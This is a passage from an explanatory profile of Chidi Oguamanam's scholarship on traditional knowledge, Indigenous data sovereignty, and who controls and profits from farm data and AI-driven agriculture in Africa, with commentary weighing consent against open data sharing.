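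Still, he does not think secrecy is always the best protection. India's Council of Scientific and Industrial Research, which had defeated the turmeric patent, set up the Traditional Knowledge Digital Library in 2001. The library contains remedies from India's old medical texts in a form that foreign patent examiners can search. By its own count, more than 200 patent applications had been rejected, withdrawn or revised because of it.

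Patent offices can use the library to stop bad patents, but it cannot make anyone pay for using a remedy. The Indian state also controls it, rather than the communities that use the medicine. In 2022, India's cabinet approved opening the library to users other than patent offices for a fee. This may be good for research, but it could also help companies look for products in a database originally meant to guard against them.

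Indigenous groups in Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United States have led the data sovereignty movement, and in those countries it is fairly clear which peoples were there before the settlers. In Africa, however, the word "Indigenous" has two meanings, as Oguamanam explains. It can refer to all black Africans, or to the smaller peoples who were already living in a territory when today's larger ethnic groups arrived.

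The meaning of "Indigenous" that a government uses affects who can claim Indigenous data sovereignty. If every Kenyan is Indigenous, the Kenyan state can claim to exercise it by keeping foreign companies away from Kenyan data. Under the narrower meaning, a minority could assert the same right against the Kenyan state. Oguamanam does not choose between the meanings, but he wants African Indigenous peoples to join the global movement quickly and is encouraged by African participation in drafting CARE.

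### Farming technology and AI

Most of this work is about data, and little of it is about AI. In the 2020 article, Oguamanam mentions AI as one of the technologies that separate genetic resources from their origins, and again when he reports complaints of "data colonialism" in Africa. His most direct writing on AI is about farming, and he wrote it with four other people.

De Beer, Foster and colleagues (2021) wrote *Smart Farming and Governing AI in East Africa* for a robotics conference in September 2021. They reviewed academic writing and policy documents on "smart" farming, which uses sensors, robots and AI to manage crops, along with projects by national governments, the United Nations and the African Union. They found four common assumptions among promoters, who were optimistic that technology would solve hunger and poverty, paid little attention to history, thought about knowledge and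 data in terms of ownership, and put humans above other living things.

Laura Foster was the lead author of the published version, *Smart Farming and Artificial Intelligence in East Africa* (2023), and Oguamanam was the fourth of its five authors. Foster and colleagues accept that the technology may help women with small farms, but warn that it could become a new way to take their knowledge and control their work. One of their historical examples is cotton in Uganda, which both men and women grew until the British introduced new growing technology for men only and it became a man's crop.

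The cotton example is a good reason to ask who will get the new machines. But a review of policy documents can show only what promoters assume. To find out whether AI has made women farmers worse off, researchers would have to compare farms with and without it. The article also objects to treating plants as things to optimise and calls them "smart" beings with their own ways of knowing. That argument goes well beyond Oguamanam's usual legal claims, and readers can reject it while accepting the concern about women farmers.

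Oguamanam (2023), writing alone, argued in *Transition to the Fourth Industrial Revolution* that African science policies have not found a proper place for Indigenous knowledge, and called for a continental strategy that gives it one. The "Fourth Industrial Revolution" is a popular label for the current wave of digital and biological technology, including AI. He describes Indigenous knowledge as one of Africa's "factor endowments", the economist's term for resources such as land, labour and minerals.

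Here he wants the continent to make more use of this knowledge, which is in slight tension with the papers on data sovereignty, where he wants communities to be able to withhold it. Both are possible if communities gain control first and then bargain, but a government in a hurry to compete in biotechnology may not wait for them to do so.

He returned to the subject in a talk in April 2024, apparently the latest time he discussed AI publicly on his own. According to the University of Illinois' *A Fascinating Look into the 4th Industrial Revolution in Africa* (2024), he called data the "new oil" and asked who owns it and who profits. He described digitisation as a "landmine for appropriation" and asked whether anyone should digitise sacred and secret knowledge at all. He also asked who would pay for the work and where to begin on a continent with so many cultures.

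Ezirigwe, de Beer and Oguamanam (2024), in *Power Contestations in the Use of Agri-food Data*, took up the companies that collect data from farms. Jane Ezirigwe, of the Nigerian Institute of Advanced Legal Studies, was the lead author. The three drew on research from several disciplines to identify five ways in which power affects farm data:

- Companies, governments and international bodies promote digital farming as the answer to hunger, which leaves less room for alternatives.
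- Designers build tools that suit large farms with a single crop, although many African farmers grow several crops together.
- Funders influence research, and policymakers often overlook Indigenous knowledge as evidence.
- Mergers and alliances give a few firms control of seeds, chemicals and data.
- Companies write contracts that decide who can use the data and who profits from it.

A farmer who buys a tractor with built-in sensors has little choice about what it records. The contract may prevent the farmer from taking past data to a competitor, or require repairs by a licensed dealer, who may be expensive and far away. Industry groups have written voluntary codes of conduct, but a study that Ezirigwe and colleagues cite found that they mostly reflect the companies' point of view. The codes also don't require companies to share benefits.

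Their evidence on research funding is less convincing. They point out that the United States and the European Union regulate genetically modified food differently based on the same science, and infer that a funder's interests may affect a study's results. But the example shows that two governments can respond differently to the same findings, not that money changed the findings.

As a remedy, they propose that governments first consult farmers, Indigenous peoples and women, then negotiate regional rules, and finally turn these into a global agreement, perhaps through the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. The agreement would be non-binding at first. They also suggest guidelines on unfair contract terms, which seem much more achievable than a new treaty.

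Ezirigwe and Oguamanam made the case to a wider audience in January 2025, in an essay for Policy Options, a Canadian magazine. They argued that Canada could lead on the issue but must first agree on what "agricultural data" means. They wrote that current laws do not properly cover information such as soil conditions and crop yields, which leaves farmers unprotected.

His 2026 article on digitising traditional knowledge, in *The Journal of World Intellectual Property*, covers museums, archives and similar institutions, as well as the 2024 WIPO treaty. The treaty allows countries to set up databases of genetic resources and associated knowledge for patent examiners, so other governments may soon face the same choices India did with its library.

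So far, his interest in AI has been in where the data comes from, who agreed to its use and who makes money from it. None of these works is about whether people can keep very capable AI systems under control. The University of Ottawa's list of his recent publications has no title on AI at all, though it is only a selection. The UNESCO commission he joined in 2026 may give him reason to write about controlling such systems.

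### Who consents, and what happens to sharing

A right to consent is of little use until someone has the authority to exercise it. Several First Nations may use the same plant, and a healer may disagree with the elected leaders of her own community. Ezirigwe and colleagues want rule-makers to deal with excluded groups "as a bloc", which would have more power against a tractor company than one farmer with a standard contract. But they also point out that rural communities are not always homogeneous, and a woman with a small farm may want something different from the men who negotiate for her.

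In a footnote to the 2019 paper, Oguamanam asks whether an outside body could manage Indigenous data if it strictly followed Indigenous law. He answers that Indigenous law has the most authority, but that management by Indigenous peoples themselves is "at the heart" of the idea. This makes it hard for a national government to take their place, but it does not settle what happens when two peoples, or two members of the same people, disagree. He seems to expect such disputes, since he lists mediation and arbitration among the skills communities need.

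Tighter control could also slow useful research. In January 2020, scientists posted the genome of the new coronavirus online, and vaccine developers started work within days, without waiting for a sample. If every user of a sequence had to find its original providers and ask their permission, some research would be delayed or never happen.

In the 2018 chapter, Oguamanam credited open data with making research cheaper and more accessible, and in 2020 he added that it can help scattered Indigenous communities work together. In farming, companies often restrict data sharing, so giving farmers more control over their data could lead to more sharing.

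His best evidence that control and sharing can go together is the First Nations health survey. The government's surveys had left out most First Nations people, and the survey First Nations ran themselves produced information that helped health programmes get funding. The Ysleta del Sur Pueblo's 90 per cent response rate also suggests that people answer more readily when they trust whoever is asking.

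But anyone can use a plant sequence that is already in a public database without the cooperation that a survey needs. The Cali Fund leaves sequences open and asks companies to pay. That may be a reasonable arrangement for a gene, but payment does not keep a ceremony secret. The community has to decide whether to allow a recording before anyone makes one, because it cannot recall the copies afterwards.
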